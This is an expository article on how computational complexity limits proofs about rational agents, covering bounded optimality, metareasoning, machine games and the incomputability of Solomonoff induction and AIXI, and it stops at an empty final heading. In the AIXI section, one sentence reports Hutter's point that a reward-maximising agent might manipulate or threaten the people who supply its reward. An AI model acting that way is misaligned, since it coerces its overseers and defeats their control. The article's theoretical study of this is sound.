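# What computational complexity limits imply for guarantees about bounded rational agents

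## Agents, guarantees and computational complexity

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Decision theory studies which action an agent should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. Classical decision theory specifies the best choice but ignores the computation needed to find it. Many proofs about rational agents also ignore this computation, so they hold only for agents with unlimited computing power. Real agents, whether people, firms or AI systems, have limited time to decide. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation, which takes time.

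A guarantee is a proved statement that an agent of a given kind meets a given standard in every environment of a given class. A bounded agent has limited computing time and memory. These limits matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a theorem about an idealised agent is reassuring only if it also holds for the bounded systems that people build and run.

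### Agents and their environments

An agent receives observations and chooses actions. Russell and Subramanian describe the agent's behavior by a function from the history of observations to the next action, aₜ = f(o₀, …, oₜ). Machine learning researchers call such a function a policy. The environment consists of a set of states, a rule for how the state changes, xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, aₜ), and a rule for what the agent sees, oₜ = h(xₜ). Either rule may involve chance.

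For example, a controller might manage a water pump that is either sound or worn. Every hour the controller reads a vibration alarm and then either runs the pump or services it. "Service after two alarms in a row, otherwise run" is a policy.

Decision theorists compare actions by assigning each outcome a number, its utility, and averaging over the states the agent thinks possible, weighted by probability: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s)·U(s, a). Suppose that running a pump for an hour earns 10 if the pump is in good condition and loses 20 if it is worn, while servicing it earns nothing. If the pump is worn with probability 0.1, running it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 0 for servicing it, so the controller should run it.

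The controller uses Bayes' rule to revise that probability when the alarm sounds: P(s | o) = P(o | s)·P(s) / P(o). Suppose the alarm sounds in 80% of hours when the pump is worn and in 20% when it is not. One alarm raises the probability of wear from 0.1 to 0.08/0.26, about 0.31. Running the pump is still slightly better, with an expected utility of 0.8. A second alarm, if the pump has not changed in between, raises the probability to 0.64. Running now has an expected utility of −9.2, so the controller should service the pump. A Bayesian agent holds probabilities over hypotheses, updates them in this way and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

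So far the controller has looked one hour ahead. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model for looking further. In an MDP the agent sees the full state, and the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. The value V of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) ]

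If a sound pump wears out with probability 0.1 in each hour of running, servicing always restores it, and γ is 0.9, then the solution is about 91.7 for a sound pump and 82.6 for a worn one. The best policy is to run a sound pump and service a worn one. With two states, this takes only school algebra, but a plant with 50 such pumps has 2⁵⁰ states, more than a quadrillion.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent gets only clues about the state, as the controller does from its alarm. It has to act on a belief b, a probability for each state, and revise it after every action a and observation o:

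b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a)·b(s)

The sum accounts for the action's effect on the pump, and the first factor accounts for the evidence from the alarm. If the probability of wear again starts at 0.1, an hour of running raises it to 0.19, and an alarm at the end of that hour raises it to 0.48. Partial observation also multiplies the cases a policy must cover. After 30 hourly readings there are over a billion possible alarm histories, and a policy written as a table needs an entry for each.

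Often nobody can say what the best possible policy would have earned, and theorists compare the agent with a fixed set of simpler strategies instead. Regret after T rounds is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best strategy π in that set Π:

R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − min over π in Π of Σₜ ℓₜ(π)

Suppose the operator buys one spare part a day from either of two suppliers, and 30 of 100 parts turn out faulty. Buying only from the first supplier would have meant 22 faults, and only from the second 41, so the regret is 30 − 22 = 8. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and theorists count that as successful learning. But regret here compares the operator only with buying from one supplier throughout. Switching suppliers at the right moment might have meant only 5 faults, and the regret would still be 8.

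### What computers can decide, and how fast

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, consisting of a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. As far as anyone knows, Turing machines can compute anything a physical computer can. A problem is uncomputable if no Turing machine gives the right answer on every input. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. There is also no general way to tell whether a machine halts when it starts on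 a blank tape, as Lance Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

Some computable problems take far more time or memory to solve than others. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how the required time or memory grows with n, the length of the input.

| Class | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program answers in polynomial time, at most a fixed power of n | Is there a road route between two towns shorter than a given length? |
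| NP | A program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Does a social network contain k people who are all friends with each other? |
| PSPACE | A program answers with polynomial memory, however long it runs | Can the first player force a win in a board game that must end within a polynomial number of moves? |
| EXP | A program answers in exponential time, 2 to the power of a polynomial in n | Can White force a win in chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on the number of moves? |
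| NEXP | A program can check a proposed solution in exponential time | The friendship question, for a network too large to write out that a short program describes |

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between finding a solution and checking one. Filling in the grid may take an hour, while checking it takes seconds. Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding one by trial is far harder, since even a network of 1,000 people contains more than 10²⁶³ groups of that size. The example also shows that polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for "feasible". With the size fixed at 300, trying every group takes about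 n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but impractical. The formal problem therefore makes the group size part of the input.

A reduction translates one problem, A, into another, B. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) states the condition that x is in A if and only if f(x) is in B, where f is a function that a computer can evaluate quickly. For example, a network contains k people of whom no two are friends exactly when swapping all friendships and non-friendships produces a network with k mutual friends. Any fast method for detecting k mutual friends can therefore also be used to detect k people of whom no two are friends.

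A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements holds", where a statement is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values meets every condition. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

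Each class in the table contains the ones above it, but only some of them have been proved to differ. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when given more time. Their proof applies the halting argument to programs with a time limit. A simulator can run any given program on that program's own text for an exponential number of steps, then return the opposite answer. A polynomial-time program finishes within that limit on long enough inputs, so no polynomial-time program can give the same answer as the simulator on every input. This proves that P ≠ EXP, and a similar theorem proves that NP ≠ NEXP. Because P ≠ EXP, at least one of the containments between P and EXP must be strict, but the theorem does not show which.

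P ≠ NP remains unproved. Fortnow believes it and, in December 2026, expected no proof in his lifetime. In late November, Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, gave P ≠ NP a 96% chance of being true in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He wrote this the day after Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Basu and Sabin report that a day later he felt a proof of P ≠ NP itself was "not far".

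If a planning problem is EXP-complete, no polynomial-time agent can solve it exactly on every input, because P ≠ EXP is proven. The same conclusion holds for an NP-complete problem only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproven.

### Typical instances, and the price of data

All these classes concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if no fast algorithm solves every instance, so it can be hard because of one rare, contrived family of instances. Average-case hardness is a stronger claim that every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because users draw their keys at random.

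A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on almost all randomly generated instances. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. But if a network of 100 points is generated by tossing a fair coin for each possible link, it contains, on average, about 61,000 sets of four points that are all linked to each other, and one such set rules out three colours. An algorithm that looks for such a set and answers "no" when it finds one settles almost every instance quickly.

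Fortnow observes in *AI and Intro Theory* that good tools now solve or approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and that a proof of completeness has become a reason to try other approaches. A worst-case advance may also bring no practical gain. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he discusses the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the worst case of 3-SAT, in October 2026. He expects it never to beat the solvers in everyday use. A worst-case hardness proof therefore shows that nobody can promise an agent's success in every environment, but not that the agent will fail in the ones it meets. The lack of a guarantee matters more when an adversary picks the environment.

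Theorems about learning often bound the number of samples, or observations, an agent needs, but not the time needed to work out what those samples imply. Suppose an unknown rule depends on 100 yes-or-no settings, so that there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. By a standard bound, (ln 2¹⁰⁰ + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any candidate that fits them all errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 7,400 examples, but testing the candidates one by one at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, if the rule depends only on whether an odd number of certain inputs are switched on, solving a system of linear equations finds it in about a million steps. The sample bound is the same in either case, so a learner cannot use it to determine whether a shortcut exists.

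### The parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee answers six questions: which agent, in which environments, by what standard, with what probability, after how long, and at what computing cost. In symbols, with V* for the best attainable value, it has roughly this form:

For every environment E in the class C, the probability is at least 1 − δ that, after T steps, the agent's value V(agent, E) is at most ε below the optimal value V*(E). The agent may use at most c operations per action.

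A guarantee for a pump controller might cover every plant whose pumps wear at a constant rate. It might state that, after 1,000 hours, the controller comes within 1 of the best attainable hourly reward with probability 0.95, using no more than a million operations an hour. An engineer can check these terms against the plant and the processor. Without the time limit, a controller could meet the guarantee even if it took longer than the plant's lifetime to perform well.

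Guarantees most often omit how much computation the agent needs, and a theorem that omits this can be true but useless. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game provably chooses the best move in every position. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. If a move should take a minute, that is 10⁵⁰ minutes, and the universe is less than 10¹⁶ minutes old. In a tournament, the program would lose every game on time, because nothing in its search responds to the clock. The theorem would still hold, because it covers only the move the program would eventually return, not what the program does in the time allowed.

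Russell and Subramanian distinguish between computable and feasible functions. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, and feasible on a given machine if some program running on that machine returns the output at the right time. Far fewer functions are feasible than computable, and the policy with the highest expected utility is often not feasible.

A guarantee proved for an ideal reasoner may still hold for a feasible agent, or it may weaken, so that the feasible agent meets a lower standard, needs longer, or succeeds in fewer environments. It may also be lost entirely, either because no feasible agent can meet the standard or because the old proof no longer applies and nobody has found another. These two cases are easy to confuse, but only the first rules out the guarantee for feasible agents. The problem is most acute for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent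 that plans over all computable environments, but it also arises for much simpler planners.

What complexity limits imply for guarantees depends heavily on the kind of proof. A proof that no program can compute an ideal agent's choices holds for all future hardware, but leaves open how well a program could approximate them. Hardness proofs usually concern the worst instance and often depend on an unproved assumption, so new mathematics could undermine them. A proof that an algorithm achieves a bound identifies a specific agent, but may bound the agent's mistakes without bounding its computation. A proof about an agent's behavior in the limit shows that it will eventually get things right, but not when. Proofs about interacting agents depend on what each agent can compute, and experiments cover only the instances that researchers chose to run. Evidence of one kind is a poor rebuttal to evidence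 of another. For example, a solver can have a good record on delivery schedules even though no program can compute an ideal agent's choices in general.

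## Definitions of rationality that count the cost of thinking

Perfect rationality, which requires the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, is still a common standard. For example, *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) measures how far a trained agent's actions fall short of those that maximise the true value function, without counting the agent's computation. Since the 1950s, other researchers have proposed standards that do count computation. These differ in what the agent or its designer optimises and in which computations are still left out.

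### Satisficing and Type II rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued from 1955 onwards that theories of choice should allow for people's limited time and computing ability. He concentrated on satisficing, in which an agent examines options until it finds one that meets a preset aspiration level. Suppose a buyer inspects second-hand pumps whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each inspection costs 2. With an aspiration level of 80, the buyer on average makes five inspections, pays 10 for them and gets a pump worth 90, for a net gain of 80. This is the highest average net gain that any aspiration level can give, compared with 71 for a level of 50 and 57.5 for a level of 95.

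Any pump the buyer accepts is guaranteed to be worth at least 80. The guarantee does not limit the length of the search, which takes more than 20 inspections about 1% of the time. To calculate the best aspiration level, the buyer must also know how pump values vary, and the example does not count the effort of that calculation. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers could work out the best aspiration level for some problems, but that satisficing did not lead to a general method for designing agents.

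In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more demanding standard, Type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". He called rationality that ignores these costs Type I. A Type II chess player with a time limit for each move would examine the lines of play that lead to the best move it could find within the limit.

### The value of a computation

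Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a rule for deciding whether to go on thinking. The value of a computation c is the expected utility of choosing after it, minus the expected utility of choosing now, minus its cost:

VOC(c) = E[ maxₐ EU(a | result of c) ] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c)

Suppose option A is worth 10 in expectation and option B is worth 9. A computation would show whether B is worth 12 or 6, which are equally likely. An agent that runs the computation picks B if it is worth 12 and A otherwise, so it gets 11 on average. Picking A at once gives 10, so the computation is worth running only if it uses resources worth less than 1.

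A computation has value only if it can change the decision. If the result for B could only be 9.5 or 8.5, the agent would pick A either way, so the computation would be worth nothing even if it used no resources. For this reason, an agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop too early. Suppose two separate computations would each raise or lower the estimate for B by 0.8. Neither can bring B above 10 alone, so each is worth zero. Together they have a one-in-four chance of raising B to 10.6, which makes the pair worth 0.15 before subtracting for the resources they use.

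To allow for such combinations, the agent has to plan its computations in advance. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this as solving a metalevel MDP, which models the reasoning process instead of the outside world. At each step, the agent either runs a computation, which has a cost, or stops thinking and acts. An agent that solves this MDP exactly maximizes expected utility minus the cost of those computations. However, this guarantee doesn't count the computation needed to solve the metalevel MDP itself.

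### Choosing what to compute

Metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform, is itself a computation. In the example above, a computation that costs 0.8 brings a net gain of 0.2. If working this out costs the agent another 0.3, it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had picked A without thinking. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states the problem formally. An agent that counts the cost C(π) of evaluating a policy π has to maximise U′(π) = U(π) − C(π). But evaluating U′ has its own cost, C′(π), which the agent should also subtract, and so on without end.

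The regress arises even when all of these problems are tractable. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers MDPs in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Metareasoning about a polynomial-time planner for these MDPs also takes polynomial time, but appreciably longer than the planning itself. The agent therefore has to decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which is another problem of the same kind.

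Metareasoning can also be intractable. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for three versions of the task in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. One version concerns anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. In their example, a newspaper company receives its orders from three cities at midnight and has to plan the delivery routes by 5 a.m. It knows exactly how much it would save for any amount of planning time spent on each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it would do best to spend all six on the third city, which saves 4 units.

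Deciding whether such a company can reach a given total is NP-complete. The proof is a reduction from the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. An item of weight c and value v becomes a city where the first c steps of computation save nothing and each of the next v steps saves one unit. If every extra step saves no more than the one before, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often break this condition, since many have a setup phase that brings no improvement.

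Another version concerns the order of tests. A robot finds a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and it must be certain which before crossing. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land, then choose the second test based on what it hears. The best single test is therefore not the best first test when there is time for two. Choosing tests optimally is PSPACE-hard in general. Deciding which of several options to evaluate first is NP-hard, even if each option allows at most one test and every possible result is −1, 0 or 1.

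If P ≠ NP, these worst-case results rule out a general guarantee that an agent can quickly find the best way to use its thinking time. Conitzer and Sandholm do not regard them as an argument against metareasoning.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising over programs instead of actions or computations. For a machine M and a set of environments **E**, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

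l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

Here L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. Utility depends on events in the world, so it already reflects any time the program spends thinking, including time spent deciding what to think about. The program may contain a crude rule for metareasoning. The rule needs no separate justification each time it is used, because it only has to be part of the program that does best overall.

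A best program always exists if the machine has finite memory. For a chess computer with 8 megabytes, there are 2 to the power of 2²⁶ possible programs, and at least one has the best expected score under tournament conditions. Bounded optimality guarantees that no other program for that machine would do better on average in the specified environments. This standard is relative, so if every program that fits on the machine plays badly, the bounded-optimal one does too.

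Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple kind of task, in which an agent runs a sequence of decision procedures and acts on the best result available when time runs out. Each procedure has a known running time and quality. If the deadline is fixed, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If results instead lose value at a steady rate over time, it is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. A random deadline can make a sequence worthwhile. Suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds. Running only the highest-quality procedure has an expected quality of 0.21, because it often fails to finish. Running the other two in order has an expected quality of 0.25, and no sequence does better.

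They also simulated a machine that reads postcodes and must sort each letter before the next arrives. At the most productive arrival rate, the bounded-optimal sequence of neural networks, chosen from 40, did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Errors in learning weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program is at most ε + 2ε_q worse than the bounded-optimal one.

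Because exact optimality depends on small details of the machine, Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

V\* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. The program would match any other program if it ran on a sufficiently faster machine.

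This weaker standard allows one program to handle many kinds of time pressure. The program runs the best procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. For any deadline t, one of these planned deadlines lies between t and 2t, and running every procedure up to and including that one takes less than 4t. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them by time t. To know when to stop, the program needs only a signal that the deadline has arrived. If instead each second of delay lowers the result's value by the same amount, it needs a suitable aspiration level, meaning a quality of result at which it stops. This stopping rule is a form of satisficing, so satisficing becomes part of an agent with a proven guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover the program's performance on the original, slower machine.

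Finding the bounded-optimal program may itself be intractable, and Russell and Subramanian accept that this is likely for richer sets of programs. Even for their simple sequences, they report a 1994 proof by John Binder that any algorithm that can only query the probability of a deadline by a given time needs exponentially many queries in the worst case to find the best sequence. However, a polynomial-time method can find a sequence within any chosen percentage of the best, so the guarantee for these sequences weakens only slightly. A designer can also spend months on a search that the agent would not have time to run, and the agent then benefits from it in every decision. If the search is too hard even for the designer, an optimal program still exists, but nobody can promise to build it.

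### Machine games

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) defines games in which each player chooses a Turing machine, and the payoff depends on both the machines' actions and their complexity, such as their running time or memory use. In one example, a player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime, winning $2 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or decline to answer and receive $1. In traditional game theory, a rational player works out the answer, however long the number is. In a machine game, working it out is better than declining only if the computation reduces the payoff by less than $1.

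The guarantee in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to another machine. Ordinary games with finitely many players and moves always have an equilibrium if players can randomise, but this is no longer true when randomising has a cost. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who randomises could avoid the cost by always playing the move that beats the opponent's most likely one. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one would gain by changing. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free and the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, under some further finiteness conditions.

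Lowering players' payoffs for using memory can also create equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if they cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds, standard theory predicts that they always defect. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, becomes an equilibrium if using memory lowers a player's payoff even slightly. A player can improve on it only by defecting in the last round, which requires memory to count the rounds. With N rounds and later payoffs discounted by a factor δ, this gains 2δᴺ. For 50 rounds and δ = 0.9, a deduction of about 0.01 for that memory removes the incentive to defect. By comparison, each round of mutual cooperation gives each player 3 before discounting.

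Halpern and Pass do not count the computation players need to find the best machine. They defend this for players who already understand the machines from experience or analysis. Their theory therefore avoids the regress by assumption, and we cannot infer from its equilibria whether a bounded player could find its own best response.

### Resource-rational analysis and the "as if" dispute

Psychologists use similar definitions to explain how people think. In the 1990s John Anderson introduced rational analysis, which predicts behavior by working out what would be optimal given a person's goals and environment. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths later developed resource-rational analysis, which adds the cost of computation. In this theory people use whichever method best balances the quality of their decisions against the computation needed to make them. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues object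 that optimization becomes harder with every added constraint. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely need to do this optimization, because evolution has already found good methods for most of their decisions.

In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) test the claim that evolution has given humans near-optimal methods by treating adaptation as a computational problem. Given a set of situations and a class of possible minds, the task is to find a mind whose actions are good enough on average and whose use of resources stays below a limit. They prove that this is NP-hard for resource-rational minds and for minds that rely on a toolbox of simple heuristics. A classically rational mind is easy to find, because a short program for exhaustive search will do, but that program is intractable to run. Evolution may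 still have succeeded, since it had to deal with one world rather than every possible set of situations, and Rich and colleagues suggest that this world may be "friendly", presenting problems that minds can solve. But an appeal to evolution does not by itself guarantee that human methods are close to optimal.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend rational analysis differently, by arguing that people behave only as if they calculated the optimal action, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics, so it does not matter if the calculation is intractable. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) examines five possible meanings of this claim and rejects them all. Unconscious or neural processing does not make the calculation tractable, because NP-hardness concerns the relation between inputs and outputs, whatever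 method produces it. Evolution could not have stored the answers in advance, because people constantly meet new situations. There is also no good evidence that any physical process solves NP-hard problems efficiently.

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that the original theory cannot be rescued by supposing that people use heuristics that usually give the optimal answer. If the theory predicts the optimal action and the heuristic produces a different one, they cannot both describe what the person does. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend replacing the theory with one that people could feasibly carry out. Approximation raises a similar problem, since it supports the theory only if there is a limit on how far the answers can be from the optimum.

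An optimal model can still be useful in research. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that systematic differences between ideal and actual behavior can reveal unknown limits on the mind, which researchers can then include in the next model. Van Rooij and colleagues likewise accept an intractable theory as a temporary working hypothesis. Neither use provides a guarantee, because a theorem about the optimal policy applies to an agent that uses a heuristic only if there is also a bound on the difference between the heuristic and the optimal policy.

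### Probabilities for unfinished computations

Good, and later Russell and Wefald, raised a more basic doubt about whether estimates made before a computation ends can satisfy the axioms of probability. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. Whether a given number is prime follows from arithmetic, so a coherent agent would have to assign a probability of 0 or 1 before doing any calculation. The same applies to the computation that would reveal B's value as 12 or 6. If the result follows from what the agent already knows, assigning even odds violates the axioms. An agent that satisfied them would already know the result and gain nothing from the computation.

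A practical reply is to treat the result as an unknown fact and estimate its probability from similar cases. About one in 35 odd numbers just above 2¹⁰⁰ is prime. A player who relies on this frequency should not guess that such a number is composite, because the expected payoff is about −$27. Halpern and Pass describe a model of this kind that includes a state where the number is prime and another where it is composite, even though only one is mathematically possible. They acknowledge that estimating such probabilities also takes computation, and that if this computation reduces a player's payoff, it is unclear what counts as an optimal decision for a player who has not yet formed an estimate.

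Bounded optimality avoids part of this difficulty because the agent itself needs no probabilities. The designer uses probabilities to compare programs, and the agent's program can be a fixed list of procedures, as in the mail sorter. But a designer who cannot work out how a program will behave faces the same problem when estimating its value. Bounded inductive rationality, a later theory, does not require an agent's estimates to be coherent at every moment. Its standard applies to those estimates over an infinite series of decisions.

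## Proofs that the ideal Bayesian agent cannot be computed

Bounded optimality leaves the designer to decide which environments an agent may face and how likely each is. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior that covers every environment a computer could simulate. In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, using this prior. Both have strong guarantees, but no program can compute either.

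### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program, receives its program as a series of coin flips. The prior probability of a string of bits x is the chance that U's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here p runs over the programs whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Shorter programs get more weight, so the prior favours simple explanations. The predicted probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x).

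Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. The coin flips produce this program with probability 2^(−K), so M gives the whole sequence at least that probability. The sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities predicted for its successive bits. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, the actual bit had a predicted probability of at most ½. More than K errors would push the product below 2^(−K), so the predictor makes at most K errors, however long the sequence is. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, the predictor gets at most 1,000 of them wrong.

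*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a similar bound for random sequences. Suppose the shortest program for the true distribution μ has K bits, and a predictor that knows μ has a total loss of L, with at most 1 lost per step. Solomonoff's predictor then loses at most 2 ln 2·K + 2√(L·ln 2·K) more than that predictor. For K = 100 and L = 10,000, the extra loss is at most about 1,800.

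Like sample bounds, these error bounds do not account for computation. Hutter notes that an ideal learner would need very little data to learn to decrypt RSA, a cipher that a short but extremely slow program can break by factoring a large public number.

### AIXI

AIXI extends the prior to environments that respond to actions. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. With a lifetime of m steps, its action at step k is

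aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ)·ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here q runs over the programs that respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ. This excludes programs that do not reproduce the agent's past, which has the same effect as Bayes' rule. The alternating sums and maxima search all possible futures, averaging over percepts and taking the best action at each step.

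Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy. It has no counterpart to the error bound, because an agent's first action can determine all its later reward. If going left leads to lasting reward in one environment and to none in another, no agent can do well in both. The measure of performance is also reward itself, and Hutter notes that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it.

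### Why no program can compute them

Leike and Hutter (2015) give a short proof that M is incomputable in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Suppose a program could compute M's predictions. We could then generate a sequence by always choosing the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. A program of some finite length K generates this sequence, so M can make at most K errors on it. But M's prediction is wrong on every bit, so no program can compute M's predictions.

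In *On the Computability of AIXI*, also from 2015, Leike and Hutter apply a similar argument to AIXI. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could simulate that policy and act as an environment. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the simulation, and 1 at every step after the first mismatch. AIXI's prior gives this environment some weight w above zero. As AIXI learns what reward its own policy gets, the value it expects from continuing to follow that policy falls below w. But the expected value of deviating stays at least w, because this environment never loses weight. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

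Neither proof depends on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, and both hold for every choice of universal machine. The argument for M also applies to predictors that run in polynomial time. For each such predictor, there is a polynomial-time sequence on which it is always wrong, so none of them can learn all the sequences that polynomial-time programs generate.

### How far each version is from computable

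The arithmetical hierarchy ranks functions by how much help a program would need to compute them. Level Δ₁ contains the computable functions. Level Δ₂ contains the limit-computable functions, for which a program can give successive answers that converge to the right one, but without indicating when they have. Level Δ₃ contains the functions that a program could approximate in this way if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Level Δ₄ contains those it could approximate with an oracle that solves the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle.

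Leike and Hutter prove that each agent is no higher than the following levels:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, infinite horizon, Hutter's original definition of value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime, original definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, revised definition of value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Optimal agent for a known computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |

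The columns differ because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, improving the estimates will never separate them, and no finite computation can confirm the tie. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε does not need to know whether the actions are tied.

The two definitions of value differ because some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop producing percepts. The original definition ignores rewards in futures that end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Having to determine whether a future continues forever also raises this agent's level of uncomputability by one. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward, so the agent chooses the first action and its level of uncomputability is lower.

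The last row shows that the difficulty comes from learning. If the environment is known, a program can compute a nearly optimal policy by searching far enough ahead. The search can still take far too long, as with the chess program that searches every line of play.

For some universal machines, AIXI cannot be computed even approximately. Leike and Hutter construct one where coming within 1/9 of the optimal value, on a scale from 0 to 1, would solve the halting problem. They construct another where the original infinite-horizon AIXI is not even limit-computable to within some fixed ε.

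The halting problem shows what limit-computability provides in practice. A program can answer "does not halt" while it simulates another program, and switch to "halts" if the simulation stops. Its answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but nobody can rely on a "does not halt" answer. Similarly, a limit-computable version of AIXI has a provisional action ready at any time, and more computation may change it. No program can calculate a sufficient waiting time in general, because it could then run the approximation for that long and return the right answer, which would make the incomputable function computable.

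For any margin above zero, some computable agent still has an expected reward, measured from the first step, within that margin of AIXI's. Discounting makes rewards after some step k negligible, so the agent only needs a table of AIXI's responses to all shorter histories. Every such table is finite and therefore computable, but no program can produce the tables for every k. As with bounded optimality, a good program exists, but there is no guaranteed way to construct it.

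### Computable substitutes

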